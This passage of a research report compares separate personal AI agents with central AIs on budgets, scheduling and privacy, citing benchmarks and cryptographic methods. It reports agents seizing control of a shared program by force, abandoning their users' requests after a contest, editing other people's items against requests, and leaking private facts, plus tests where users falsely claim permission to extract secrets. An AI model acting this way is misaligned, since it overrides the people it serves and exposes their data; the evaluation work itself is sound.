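The results therefore show that good instructions can make a team better than an uninstructed coordinator, but nobody has yet published a comparison with an equally well-instructed coordinator in these environments. The researchers designed the remedies after studying how the teams had failed and tested them in the same scenarios, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

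In the version where only the team lead can change jobs, the arrangement is much like a central AI. Each researcher still has an agent representing them, but one agent that works for none of them decides what runs. The test supports giving somebody authority over a shared budget at least as much as it supports using separate agents.

Appointing a team lead did not help with the group order. When the researchers reran failed cases and allowed only the lead to check out, the groups honoured the request 47.4% of the time with Opus 5 and 29.4% with Sonnet 5, about the same as when the failed cases were rerun without changes. A software check that refused a checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. The house rules in the table were less effective because agents often ignored them. One rule required agents to ask before changing another person's items,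 but of the edits to other people's items that went against the request, more than 90% still came before any message from that person's agent.

### Information that cost nothing

The coordinator for the computing budget began with a summary of all four queues, including Rosa's admission that Friday would be fine and Omar's that his checks were routine. For the group dinner, the coordinator could open everybody's notes on food and health. It didn't have to work out whom to ask, and nobody had a reason to mislead it, because the users followed a script. In that respect it was closer to an all-knowing AI than to a central AI that people could use in practice.

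A real laboratory would run the system every night. Rosa would soon notice that her honest answer had put her last in the queue, and her next job might well be urgent. Honest users helped the teams too, since each agent received a truthful account from its own user. But a person has less reason to mislead an agent that works only for her than one that weighs her wishes against her colleagues'. Scripted honesty therefore probably inflates the coordinator's results more than the teams'.

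Collecting the facts also takes work. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes assistants that had to gather information from several people. Some didn't contact everybody who mattered, asked questions that were too specific, or stopped before they had what they needed. Some scheduling agents committed to a plan before they knew when everyone was free. Asking more often only partly solves the problem, because each question takes somebody's time, and too many make the whole group less productive.

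### When the users' wishes contradict each other

In the tests so far, a sensible compromise was always available, even if somebody had to go without. Anthropic tested a case without one. It asked three agents, all running the same Claude model, to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

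Each run ended in one of four ways: one agent shut the others out, all but one of the agents gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict was unresolved when time ran out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were unresolved when time ran out. In some Mythos runs, though, one agent took control by force before the three agreed on a truce, so more capable models were not simply more peaceful.

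A truce was usually good for the program, but not always what the users would have chosen. Some agents stopped and asked for a human to decide, which seems right. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the three languages, and the agents whose languages lost abandoned what their users had asked for. The agents in Anthropic's book market made a similar choice when they accepted worse books so that everyone would get one.

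A single agent with all three requests in its context would have detected immediately that they were incompatible, and nobody would have had to fight over the program. It would still have needed a way to decide between the users. Even if current models can share out a token budget, they may not be able to make that decision reliably.

### One agent with many users

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, each as a single agent serving several people. Developers train most models on conversations with one user, and the usual chat format has only one place for a user's words. To serve a group, a program has to put everybody's messages in that one place, labelled by sender. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, measures how well models handle this in three kinds of task.

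In the task on conflicting instructions, between 2 and 10 users make requests, and the model has to follow the person with more authority when requests conflict. For example, a chief executive might halt a project while an engineer asks for it to continue. One score measures whether the model picks the right requests, with penalties for wrongly accepting or refusing one. Another measures whether its answer meets the users' requirements, such as a limit on length.

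In the access-control task, the model has to protect confidential information, such as salary records, through ten rounds of conversation. It must answer people who are allowed to see the information and refuse the rest, some of whom falsely claim to have permission or pressure the model. The last task is to find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend. The table shows the four models with the highest average scores.

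| Model | Picks the right requests | Carries them out | Keeps secrets | Serves authorised users | Arranges the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The best models are now good at deciding whose instructions count, but conflict still makes them less accurate. GPT-5.6-sol met 94.2% of the requirements when the users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed. For the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. Models may also treat job titles as a sign of authority. When Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to someone with a junior title and said so clearly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, though three other models were unaffected.

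The access-control scores show a trade-off between privacy and helpfulness. GPT-5.6-sol almost never revealed a secret, but it failed to help authorised users about 40% of the time. Sonnet 5 helped more people but leaked more, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. An agent that passes a single privacy check may still leak secrets later in the same conversation.

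Having other people present made the models less helpful. When Yang and colleagues reran the task with only one person talking to the model, all four models served authorised users better, with GPT-5.2 improving by 39 points. The effect on secrecy was mixed. Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets better with one person than with a group, while GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker and in none when legitimate users were also present.

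Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed one time in five. Most models did worse when people gave their availability only after the model asked, and GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0%. Larger groups also made the task harder. In one conversation, an older model, Llama-3-70B, said everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said that time was impossible.

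Yang and colleagues also ran a version with the same participants and constraints in which one organiser spoke for everyone and answered from their calendars. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested. When everyone's availability was stated at the start, GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% and Sonnet 4.5 from 66.4% to 89.7%. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of several people who answer separately and press for their own preferences, rather than in finding a time that fits.

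This matters for the token budget, where the coordinator received one tidy summary of what four researchers wanted, much like the model with a single organiser. The coordinator's lead over the teams would probably have been smaller if the researchers had written to it separately, changed their minds and argued. We can't estimate how much smaller from Muses-Bench, because it has no version in which each user has their own agent. Its users are also simulated, and using a weaker model to simulate them lowered success at arranging meetings by 3 to 28 points.

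Accounts from real workplaces are still rare. The publisher and software company Every (2026) gave each employee an AI assistant, which it was also developing as a product, and concluded that this had been "the wrong starting point". It plans to replace them with shared team agents, each with a defined job. Some assistants were useful, including one that sped up a writer's work and one that handled bug reports. But many reported having no access to apps they were connected to, or didn't follow directions, and they needed constant upkeep.

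Those are faults of individual agents. An assistant that forgets which apps it can use would be just as annoying if ten people shared it, so Every's experience is weak evidence about coordination. It does point to maintenance work that the experiments leave out. Somebody has to keep each agent working, and a company with one agent per employee has many more to look after.

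## What agents give away when they coordinate

Several of the teams that shared a budget, a clinic or a dinner would have done better if their agents had exchanged more information or done so earlier. But agents that act for different people can't share everything, because a fact that helps schedule a meeting may also embarrass the person it concerns or weaken their position in the next negotiation.

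### How a private fact gets out

Suppose Ben can't pay more than 60 for the bicycle because he has lost his job. His agent could reveal the limit to Ana's agent by stating it, and could also reveal the job loss by giving it as the reason for turning down a price of 65. The refusal would work just as well without the reason.

Justifications are risky because they combine private details with useful facts. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 265 invented workplace decisions, such as who should take on which task. In one test, a single agent running GPT-5.6-sol held all the data and had to pick out the relevant facts, with instructions that stressed privacy. It included 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the decision, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical appointment that makes somebody unavailable at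 ten.

An agent can also give a fact away without stating it. In an example from Wang and Jiang (2026), an agent asks for flat routes under a kilometre, a rest stop every 200 metres and no exposure to cold. It never mentions an illness, but anyone can guess that there is one. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that an agent may also word a detail appropriately but put it in a calendar entry or group thread that too many people can read.

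Refusals and concessions are harder to avoid, because bargaining consists of them. Suppose Ana's agent knows only that Ben's limit lies between 0 and 100, and Ben's agent truthfully accepts or refuses each price that Ana's agent suggests. Ben's agent accepts 50, refuses 75, refuses 62.50 and accepts 56.25. Ana's agent now knows that the limit lies between 56.25 and 62.50, although Ben's agent never stated it. Ben's agent could make the limit harder to infer by refusing some prices that Ben would accept, at the risk of losing the sale. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, requires an agent to record an estimate of the other side's limit with every offer. The other side doesn't see this estimate.

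Leakage accumulates through answers like Ben's four, none of which revealed much alone. In *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents talked for either one turn or six, each with a long list of facts about its own user. With one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the longer conversations leaked about three times as much. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Thinking, length made no difference. An instruction to share only what suits the context cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage over six turns by 43%, but didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, which leaked little anyway. All the models were open and much smaller than those behind commercial agents, so the threefold rise is possible but not necessarily typical.

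### Whether information suits its setting

Ben's doctor knows facts about his health that would be out of place in a message to his landlord. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based a theory on this observation in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She addressed shopper cards and cameras in public places, where older theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers. Her standard, *contextual integrity*, requires that information be appropriate to the context in which someone gathers or spreads it, and that it move according to that context's norms.

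Any such flow of information can be described by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. Changing one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, an employee's agent may tell the personnel department about her medical appointment, but if a colleague asks whether she is free at ten, the agent need only answer "no".

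The standard is easy to state but hard to program. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant contexts and norms may be difficult to identify in advance, since an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services. People also don't always agree on the norms. When Gupta and colleagues asked human annotators to check their labels, the annotators agreed with 86.5% of the judgments about what suited a task and 80.6% of those about who could see it. Nissenbaum (2007) offers contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating flows of information and doesn't claim that it fully defines privacy.

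Such mistakes already happen outside experiments. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions a startup's agent that in 2025 accidentally disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition.

### Five calendars

Calendars make leakage easier to measure, because each slot is either free or taken. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five agents a private calendar with 16 slots, most of them already filled with errands. The agents then had to schedule five meetings, one after another, each involving three of the five people. They exchanged messages, and then each agent booked a slot separately. A meeting counted only if all three had chosen the same slot and every earlier meeting was still in place.

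Agents often had to move an errand to make room. In 45 of the 90 tasks, moving any errand had a cost of 1. In the other 45, the cost was 1, 2 or 3. A solver that had access to all five calendars found the schedule with the lowest cost, called the full-information optimum. *Excess cost* is the cost to an agent's user above that optimum.

To measure leakage, Zou and colleagues started from an observer who knows nothing about another person's calendar and so puts the chance that any slot is taken at 0.5. After the messages, the observer's belief about slot k is bₖ, and the leakage is

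Σ |bₖ − 0.5|, summed over the 16 slots.

If an observer becomes certain whether each of four slots is free or taken, its belief about each slot has shifted by 0.5, for a total of 2 units. Certainty about the whole calendar would total 8 units. The measure weights all slots equally, so learning about a trip to the library counts as much as learning about a court date.

The researchers first ran three scheduling protocols that use no AI and send only fixed types of message. In IMAP, one participant asks the others for their cost for every slot and picks the slot with the lowest total. In DSM, the organiser offers a set of slots, and the others score each one on a twelve-level scale. DSM has one setting that allows up to twelve slots per offer and a more private one that allows at most two. In SD-MAP, the organiser proposes one slot at a time, and the others reply only that it is possible or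 impossible. The table shows the tasks with varied costs.

| Protocol | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP, all costs | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| DSM, broad offers | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
| DSM, narrow offers | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| SD-MAP, yes or no | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.08 |

SD-MAP's agents revealed very little, so it often chose a slot that displaced something important. The organiser can't tell from a bare "possible" whether the slot would displace a haircut or a job interview. DSM with broad offers leaked the most, almost twice as much as IMAP, partly because its organiser also reveals free slots of its own with every offer, but it still did slightly worse than IMAP.

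IMAP in effect creates a central planner for one meeting. The planner learns how much each slot would inconvenience people but not why, which suggests that agents can make a good joint decision with fewer private facts than they tend to reveal in open conversation. Those facts must be reported honestly, and CalBench assumes that nobody lies.

### What the language models revealed

In the main test, seven language models worked in mixed teams to schedule the same kinds of meeting in ordinary English. The figures below are again for varied costs. Uneven burden is the gap between an agent's excess cost and its team's average.

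| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Uneven burden | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.60 |

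These leakage scores aren't comparable with those of the protocols. Leakage can't be calculated directly from free text, which has no fixed meaning, so Zou and colleagues asked each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the others' slots had changed. They counted only changes in the right direction and subtracted an allowance for the information that scheduling requires. The answers were unreliable, since only 52.8% of the reported changes were towards the truth. An outside model that read the same messages found 71% more leakage than the agents reported. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for judging how much the agents learned.

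Models that leaked less private information did not consistently have higher excess cost. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little and had a high excess cost, but Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest excess cost of all. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked more than four times as much as Llama, yet its excess cost was slightly higher.

Llama's result looks better than it was, though, because excess cost counts only the meetings that agents schedule. Giving up on a high-cost meeting therefore improves the score, and a team that scheduled nothing would get zero, the best possible score. Llama's agents missed 23% of their meetings. Among agents that completed their full set, across both kinds of task, Llama drops from first to sixth of seven, while DeepSeek ties for first with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

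Leakage correlates loosely with success in the table. The two leakiest models scheduled the most meetings, and the two most discreet scheduled the fewest. But in the tasks where all errands cost the same, Qwen 3.6 Plus scheduled the most, 93%, with little more than half of DeepSeek's leakage. The rankings cover only seven models, which worked in mixed teams, so they don't establish that disclosure caused the success. They do suggest that disclosing too little hurts scheduling, and that some of what the talkative models disclosed didn't help their users.

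For example, the agent that opened the discussion of a meeting leaked about a quarter more than the agents that spoke after it, and its user's excess cost was no lower. Agents also passed on what others had told them. In an earlier set of 504 games, in which each team ran a single model, a keyword search flagged nearly a fifth of the messages as relaying a third agent's availability. Some of this relaying is useful, but once Ben's agent has told Ana's agent when he is free, it can't control who else finds out.

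The agents were better at keeping the contents of the calendars private. Each errand had a private description, in one case an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. No agent revealed any of these descriptions in the 90 main tasks. In the earlier games, some of which included an agent that pried, 35 of about 37,000 messages revealed private descriptions.

### When silence shifts the burden

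Suppose a meeting could take place on Monday or Tuesday. Monday would displace Ben's dental appointment, an inconvenience of 3 for him, and Tuesday would displace Ana's shopping, an inconvenience of 1 for her. If Ben's agent reports only that Monday is possible, the others have no reason to prefer Tuesday, and Ben may lose his appointment. He may also lose it if Ana's agent doesn't disclose that she could easily shop another day.

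GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have had this problem. It offered its own slots about as often as the other models, but mentioned its own burdens or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the others. The instructions forbade exact figures but allowed an agent to say that a change would be difficult. GPT-5.4 Mini had the most uneven burdens, and its own users' excess burden was at least two and a half times that of any other model's users, so withholding this information probably hurt mainly the users it was meant to protect. Llama 4 Maverick leaked less and had the most even burdens. A personal agent can therefore be both discreet and fair if it withholds the reason for an appointment but says how much moving it would matter.

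### Leaks within one person's life

CalBench has one type of private data and one kind of boundary, between users. Wang and Jiang's benchmark, AgentSocialBench, also covers the boundaries between parts of one person's life. In its 352 scenarios, a user may have separate agents for health, money and social plans. For example, Sarah is having chemotherapy, and her friends are planning a hike. Her health agent has to tell her social agent that she needs a short, shaded trail without revealing the diagnosis.

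Without privacy instructions, the eight models leaked 40% to 67% of the private facts across domains of this kind. When agents of different users dealt with each other, they leaked 14% to 29%. A request from another of Sarah's own agents looks like routine cooperation, while the boundary with a stranger's agent is obvious. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a diagnosis that reaches Sarah's social agent may never reach the hikers.

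Giving each person one agent removes those internal messages but doesn't teach the agent which information is appropriate to share where. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that worked across one user's email, calendar and to-do lists. Twelve leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios. Some copied private items that were next to the right one on the screen, and others answered a vague request with far too much information.

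In AgentSocialBench, privacy instructions had surprisingly little effect on leakage. The fullest version listed what an agent must not share, suggested vaguer phrases to use instead, and included a checklist to go through before sharing anything. With these instructions, average leakage fell from 36% to 32% in two-party scenarios. It rose from 11% to 13% in scenarios with three or more parties, which Wang and Jiang ran with six of the models.

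They call the rise the *abstraction paradox*. An agent that would have said nothing about somebody's diet now has an approved phrase, so it says that the person "has some health considerations that affect meal choices". The evaluating model counts this as a partial leak. Between 10% and 20% of the facts that agents had previously withheld became partial leaks. But of the facts they had previously disclosed in full, 77% to 93% became partial leaks or were no longer disclosed at all. The totals count partial and full leaks equally, so they understate how much the instructions helped. Sarah would surely prefer a vague remark about her health to the name of her disease, but it is still better to instruct agents to leave the topic out when nobody needs it.

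### One AI that holds everything

A central AI needs no messages between agents, so Ana's agent can't learn Ben's limit from his refusals. But the AI's decisions can also reveal private facts. If both people report honestly under the midpoint rule, Ana can work out from the price of 50 and her own report of 40 that Ben reported 60. She would have learned less from the price of 52 that the haggling agents settled on. Cryptography can hide both numbers from the AI, but it can't stop Ana from working out Ben's number from the price.

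Gupta and colleagues compared the three arrangements directly, using eight models. In the first, one agent held everybody's data. In the second, each user had an agent, and all messages went through a hub. In the third, the agents worked as a peer-to-peer team. The table shows averages over the eight models, all of which were given strong privacy instructions.

| Arrangement | Unsuitable details included | Details that reached the wrong user | Required facts gathered | Correct decisions |
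|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all data | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Agents with a hub | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Separate agents leaked less, but mostly because they shared less of everything. Dividing the first column by the third gives ratios of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.33, so the separate agents were hardly better at telling suitable details from unsuitable ones.

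The 100% in the table is an assumption. Gupta and colleagues treat every fact as exposed to every user once they all share an agent, although an AI can know a secret without revealing it. The models in Muses-Bench kept most secrets from unauthorised users but revealed them more often as conversations went on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), traces such failures to single-user training, which leaves a model with no reliable way to track whose information is whose. It recommends a separate context for each principal. Separate contexts prevent mix-ups, but a central AI has to combine people's data at some point to find them a joint plan.

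Shared memory can also turn separate agents into something close to a central AI. When Gupta and colleagues gave a shared memory to a peer-to-peer team running GPT-5.6-sol, the team gathered more of the required facts and its messages contained fewer unsuitable details. But the share of details that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions, because the agents were putting secrets in the shared memory instead of in their messages.

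### Many small leaks or one large breach

Suppose a thousand people keep their data either with a thousand separate agents or in one central store, and each agent or store has a 1% chance of a breach each year. Either way, an average of ten people a year have their data exposed. With separate agents, some people are affected almost every year, while the central store may go for decades without a breach and then expose all thousand people at once.

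The two chances are unlikely to be equal in practice. A thief has more to gain from the central store, which also links people's data, so one break-in reveals both Ana's 40 and Ben's 60. But a large company can afford better security than a thousand individuals. None of the experiments here helps settle this, because they measure what agents reveal in conversation, not how often somebody breaks into a store.

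Which danger matters more also depends on who could misuse the information. If Ana learns that Ben would pay 60, he may lose most of his gain from the sale, but a stranger could do little with that number. Small leaks between agents are the main worry for bargaining limits. A large breach is worse for medical records and passwords, because they are valuable to strangers. Small leaks can also add up to a large one. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may recombine scattered disclosures in ways that no single organisation could foresee, and that an organisation can't take data back once another has it.

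Many users of personal agents currently face both dangers, because their agents talk to other people's agents and one provider may store everybody's data. Separate agents reduce the damage from a large breach only if different companies, or the users' own devices, hold the data.

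## Reaching a joint decision without pooling the data

A trusted central party could collect everyone's private data, announce a decision and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how a group can get the same result without one, by exchanging messages that are meaningless on their own. Personal agents could in principle use these methods to reach a joint decision without revealing their principals' data to each other or to anyone else.

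### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Ana, Ben and Cleo want to buy a tent together for 110. Ana can spend 30, Ben 50 and Cleo 40, but none of them wants to tell the others their budget. Their agents can find the total of the three budgets by *additive secret sharing*. They calculate modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. Ana's agent picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 412 and 873, and then chooses a third, 745, so that the three add up to 2030, which counts as 30. It keeps the first share and sends one of the remaining two to each of the other agents. Ben's and Cleo's agents do the same with their budgets.

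| | Ana's agent holds | Ben's agent holds | Cleo's agent holds | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Ana's budget | 412 | 873 | 745 | 30 |
| Shares of Ben's budget | 268 | 591 | 191 | 50 |
| Shares of Cleo's budget | 935 | 77 | 28 | 40 |
| Sum modulo 1000 | 615 | 541 | 964 | 120 |

Each agent adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals sum to 2120, which counts as 120, so the group can afford the tent. Ben's agent has seen only one share of Ana's budget, 873, which fits every budget from 0 to 999 equally well. Even two of her three shares would reveal nothing about her budget.

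Addition is easy because each agent can do its part alone. To multiply or compare numbers, the agents have to exchange further messages. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how to do this for any calculation that can be written as a *circuit*, a network of simple operations on bits. The agents hold shares of every operation's result but combine only the shares of the final answer. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) defines this technique, *secure multi-party computation*, as one in which each agent learns its own result and nothing about the others' information beyond what that result reveals.

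Andrew Yao had already found a method for two parties. Ana and Ben could use it to check whether Ben's limit is at least as high as Ana's. Ana's agent gives every wire in the circuit two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts the table of each operation so that one pair of keys unlocks only one row. Ben's agent receives the keys for Ana's bits without knowing which bits they stand for. It gets the keys for Ben's bits through *oblivious transfer*, a procedure that gives it only the keys it chooses and hides the choice from Ana's agent. It can then work through the circuit, unlocking one row in each table, until it reaches a yes or a no.

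These methods protect an honest party's number even when everyone else cheats, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard for computers as cryptographers believe. Without that assumption, the known methods work only if fewer than a third of the parties cheat.

### Replacing a mediator with messages

A trusted party can also give advice, and sometimes the advice works only if each side doesn't know what the other was told. Suppose two delivery agents arrive at the same loading bay, and each can yield or insist. If both yield, they get 4 each. If only one insists, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. This is the game of Chicken, which Dodis, Halevi and Rabin use as their example in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*.

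When each agent chooses independently, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is one where each insists half the time, and they average 2.5. If they toss a coin for who insists, they average 3. A mediator can do better by picking at random among three outcomes: the first agent yields, the second yields, or both do. It tells each agent only its own part, because an agent told to yield would insist if it knew that the other would yield too. An agent told to insist gets 5, the highest possible payoff. An agent told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so it expects 2.5 whether it obeys or not. Both agents can therefore follow the advice, and they average 3⅓.

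Dodis and colleagues proved that two agents can get the same payoffs without the mediator if they can talk beforehand, their computing power is limited, and secure two-party protocols exist. In their method, the first agent shuffles and encrypts the list of outcomes, each containing one piece of advice for each agent. The second agent picks an entry it can't read, scrambles the encryption so that the first won't recognise the entry, and disguises its own advice by adding a random number. The first agent decrypts the entry, reads its own advice and sends back the disguised part. The second then subtracts its random number to read its advice.

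An agent that catches the other cheating can threaten to punish it, but the punishment may also hurt the agent that carries it out, so the cheat may not believe the threat. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without such empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* describes a variant of the original method that avoids them in a limited class of games.

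Larger groups have more options, because honest agents can outvote or expose a cheat. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern worked out how many agents a group needs. In the table, n is the size of the group, k is the number of agents that may collude for their own gain, and t is the number that may do anything, perhaps because they are malicious or faulty. In the last three rows, an agent may still gain a little by cheating, but the group can make that gain as small as it likes.

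| What the agents have besides private channels | Condition | Group needed for k = 1, t = 0 | Group needed for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| A punishment that deters cheats, and knowledge of everyone's payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| A channel on which everybody receives the same message | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted registry of public keys | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

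For the first four rows, they also proved that some mediators can't be replaced in smaller groups under the same conditions. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that more than 3k agents are enough even without empty threats, but more than 4k are needed if messages can take arbitrarily long. Personal agents on the internet are closer to the case with arbitrary delays, since an agent that refuses to answer looks just like one whose message is late.

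These counts assume that the agents are independent. If one provider runs all five agents in a group, it can make them all collude, and then none of the conditions holds.

An agent may also stop taking part once it has the answer, leaving the others without it. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) address this in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* by having the agents repeat the last step. In each round, the combined shares reveal the answer only with some probability, and no agent can tell beforehand whether they will. If anyone withholds a share, the others quit. Suppose an agent values the answer at 10 if everyone learns it and at 40 if it alone does. If each round has a 1/4 chance of revealing the answer, an agent that withholds its share gets 40 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 10, the same as it would get by cooperating, so it gains nothing by cheating.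 The group needs four rounds on average. Setting the probability this way requires knowing how much each agent would gain from being the only one to learn the answer.

### False inputs, revealing answers and cost

Secure computation guarantees the correct answer for the numbers the agents enter, but the agents may enter false numbers. If Ben's agent enters 0 instead of 50, the computed total is 70. Ana and Cleo conclude they can't afford the tent, while Ben adds his 50 back and knows the real total is 120. The same lie would have fooled a trusted central party, as Abraham and colleagues point out for a similar calculation. Cryptography therefore doesn't change the incentives to misreport, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit on sales still applies.

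The answer can also reveal a secret, just as the midpoint price revealed Ben's limit for the bicycle. If only Ana and Ben add up their budgets and get 80, Ana can subtract her 30 and learn that Ben has 50. With Cleo included, Ana learns only that the other two have 90 together, but Ben and Cleo can work out Ana's budget if they tell each other theirs. Repeating the calculation can also reveal a budget. If Cleo drops out and the total falls from 120 to 80, the others learn that she has 40. The agents can reduce this risk by computing only what they need, which for the tent is whether the total reaches 110.

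Computation time is the largest obstacle for AI agents. Adding three budgets takes very little, but judging whether two research groups are working on the same idea takes a language model, which is an enormous circuit. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that runs a small model, LLaMA-7B, under multi-party computation at about five minutes per token, so a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours. For now, agents can use these methods for sums, comparisons and simple auctions, but not for open conversation.

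### Noise, and who chooses how much

*Differential privacy* limits what an answer reveals about any one person, however much else the reader knows. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ only in one person's entry, and any set O of possible answers,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

With ε = 0.1, changing Ben's entry can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and with ε = 0 the answer doesn't depend on the data.

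The usual way to meet this standard is to add random noise. If budgets run from 0 to 100, one person can change the total by at most 100, and for ε = 1 the noise has an average size of 100. That makes the total useless to three people buying a tent. For 10,000 people with an average budget of 40, the same noise is an average error of only 0.025% of the total. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about many people much better than decisions about a few. A bicycle sale has to depend on Ben's limit, but with ε = 0.1, raising his limit from 0 to 60 could make the sale only slightly more likely.

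If each of the 10,000 people adds their own noise before sharing, nobody needs to trust a central party, but the average error in the total rises from 100 to more than 11,000.

In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) study what happens when participants choose their own noise levels. The participants, who might be hospitals researching a rare disease, differ in how much they mind losing privacy. Each decides whether to join and which ε to use, and only those who join get the resulting estimate. The paper compares this with a central designer who makes both choices for everyone.

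Suppose n hospitals average figures between 0 and 1, and the harm to each hospital from lost privacy is c times its ε. Each hospital's noise adds 2/(n²ε²) to the variance of the average. A hospital that counts only harm to itself minimises cε + 2/(n²ε²), so it chooses ε³ = 4/(cn²). But its noise harms all n hospitals, so the best choice for the group is ε³ = 4/(cn). With a thousand hospitals, each one chooses an ε ten times too small, which makes the noise in the average ten times too large.

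Bassily and colleagues find that full decentralisation is highly inefficient in large groups because participants protect their privacy too much. Either large coalitions don't form, or they form and produce poor estimates. Whether a decentralised group gains much from sharing depends on the form of its privacy costs, which depends on what an attacker can observe. A central designer makes sharing worthwhile under very different conditions, and even where both arrangements improve on not sharing, the decentralised one does significantly worse. The comparison uses the best coalition that is stable without a designer, so an actual group could do worse.

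A small amount of central control removes most of the loss from free choice. If a designer sets one ε for everybody but lets each participant stay out, the result is within a constant factor of the fully central optimum for every kind of privacy cost in the model. The designer needs the authority to set ε but doesn't need to see anyone's data. A constant factor can still be a noticeable loss in practice, but it doesn't keep growing with the size of the group, as the loss from free choice does.

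### Passing on only coarse answers

A *federated* design leaves each set of data where it is and sends only results to a coordinator. Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026) outline one for AI agents in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*. Separate agents hold a person's medical and financial records. They never communicate with each other, and the medical agent gets no information about her debts. If she asks for an affordable treatment for high blood pressure, each agent turns its exact data into a range or a broad category before replying to the coordinator.

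This design takes little computation and needs no cryptography, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on what the coordinator can infer from the answers. Coarse answers also lose information that the decision may need. If Ana's and Ben's agents round their limits into bands of 20, her limit of 40 falls in the band from 40 to 59 and his limit of 60 falls in the band from 60 to 79, so the coordinator can tell that a sale is worthwhile. If Ben's limit were 55, both limits would fall in the same band, and the coordinator couldn't tell. Pesare and colleagues propose the design but haven't measured how much information it leaks or how often it fails.

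### An AI mediator in a sealed machine

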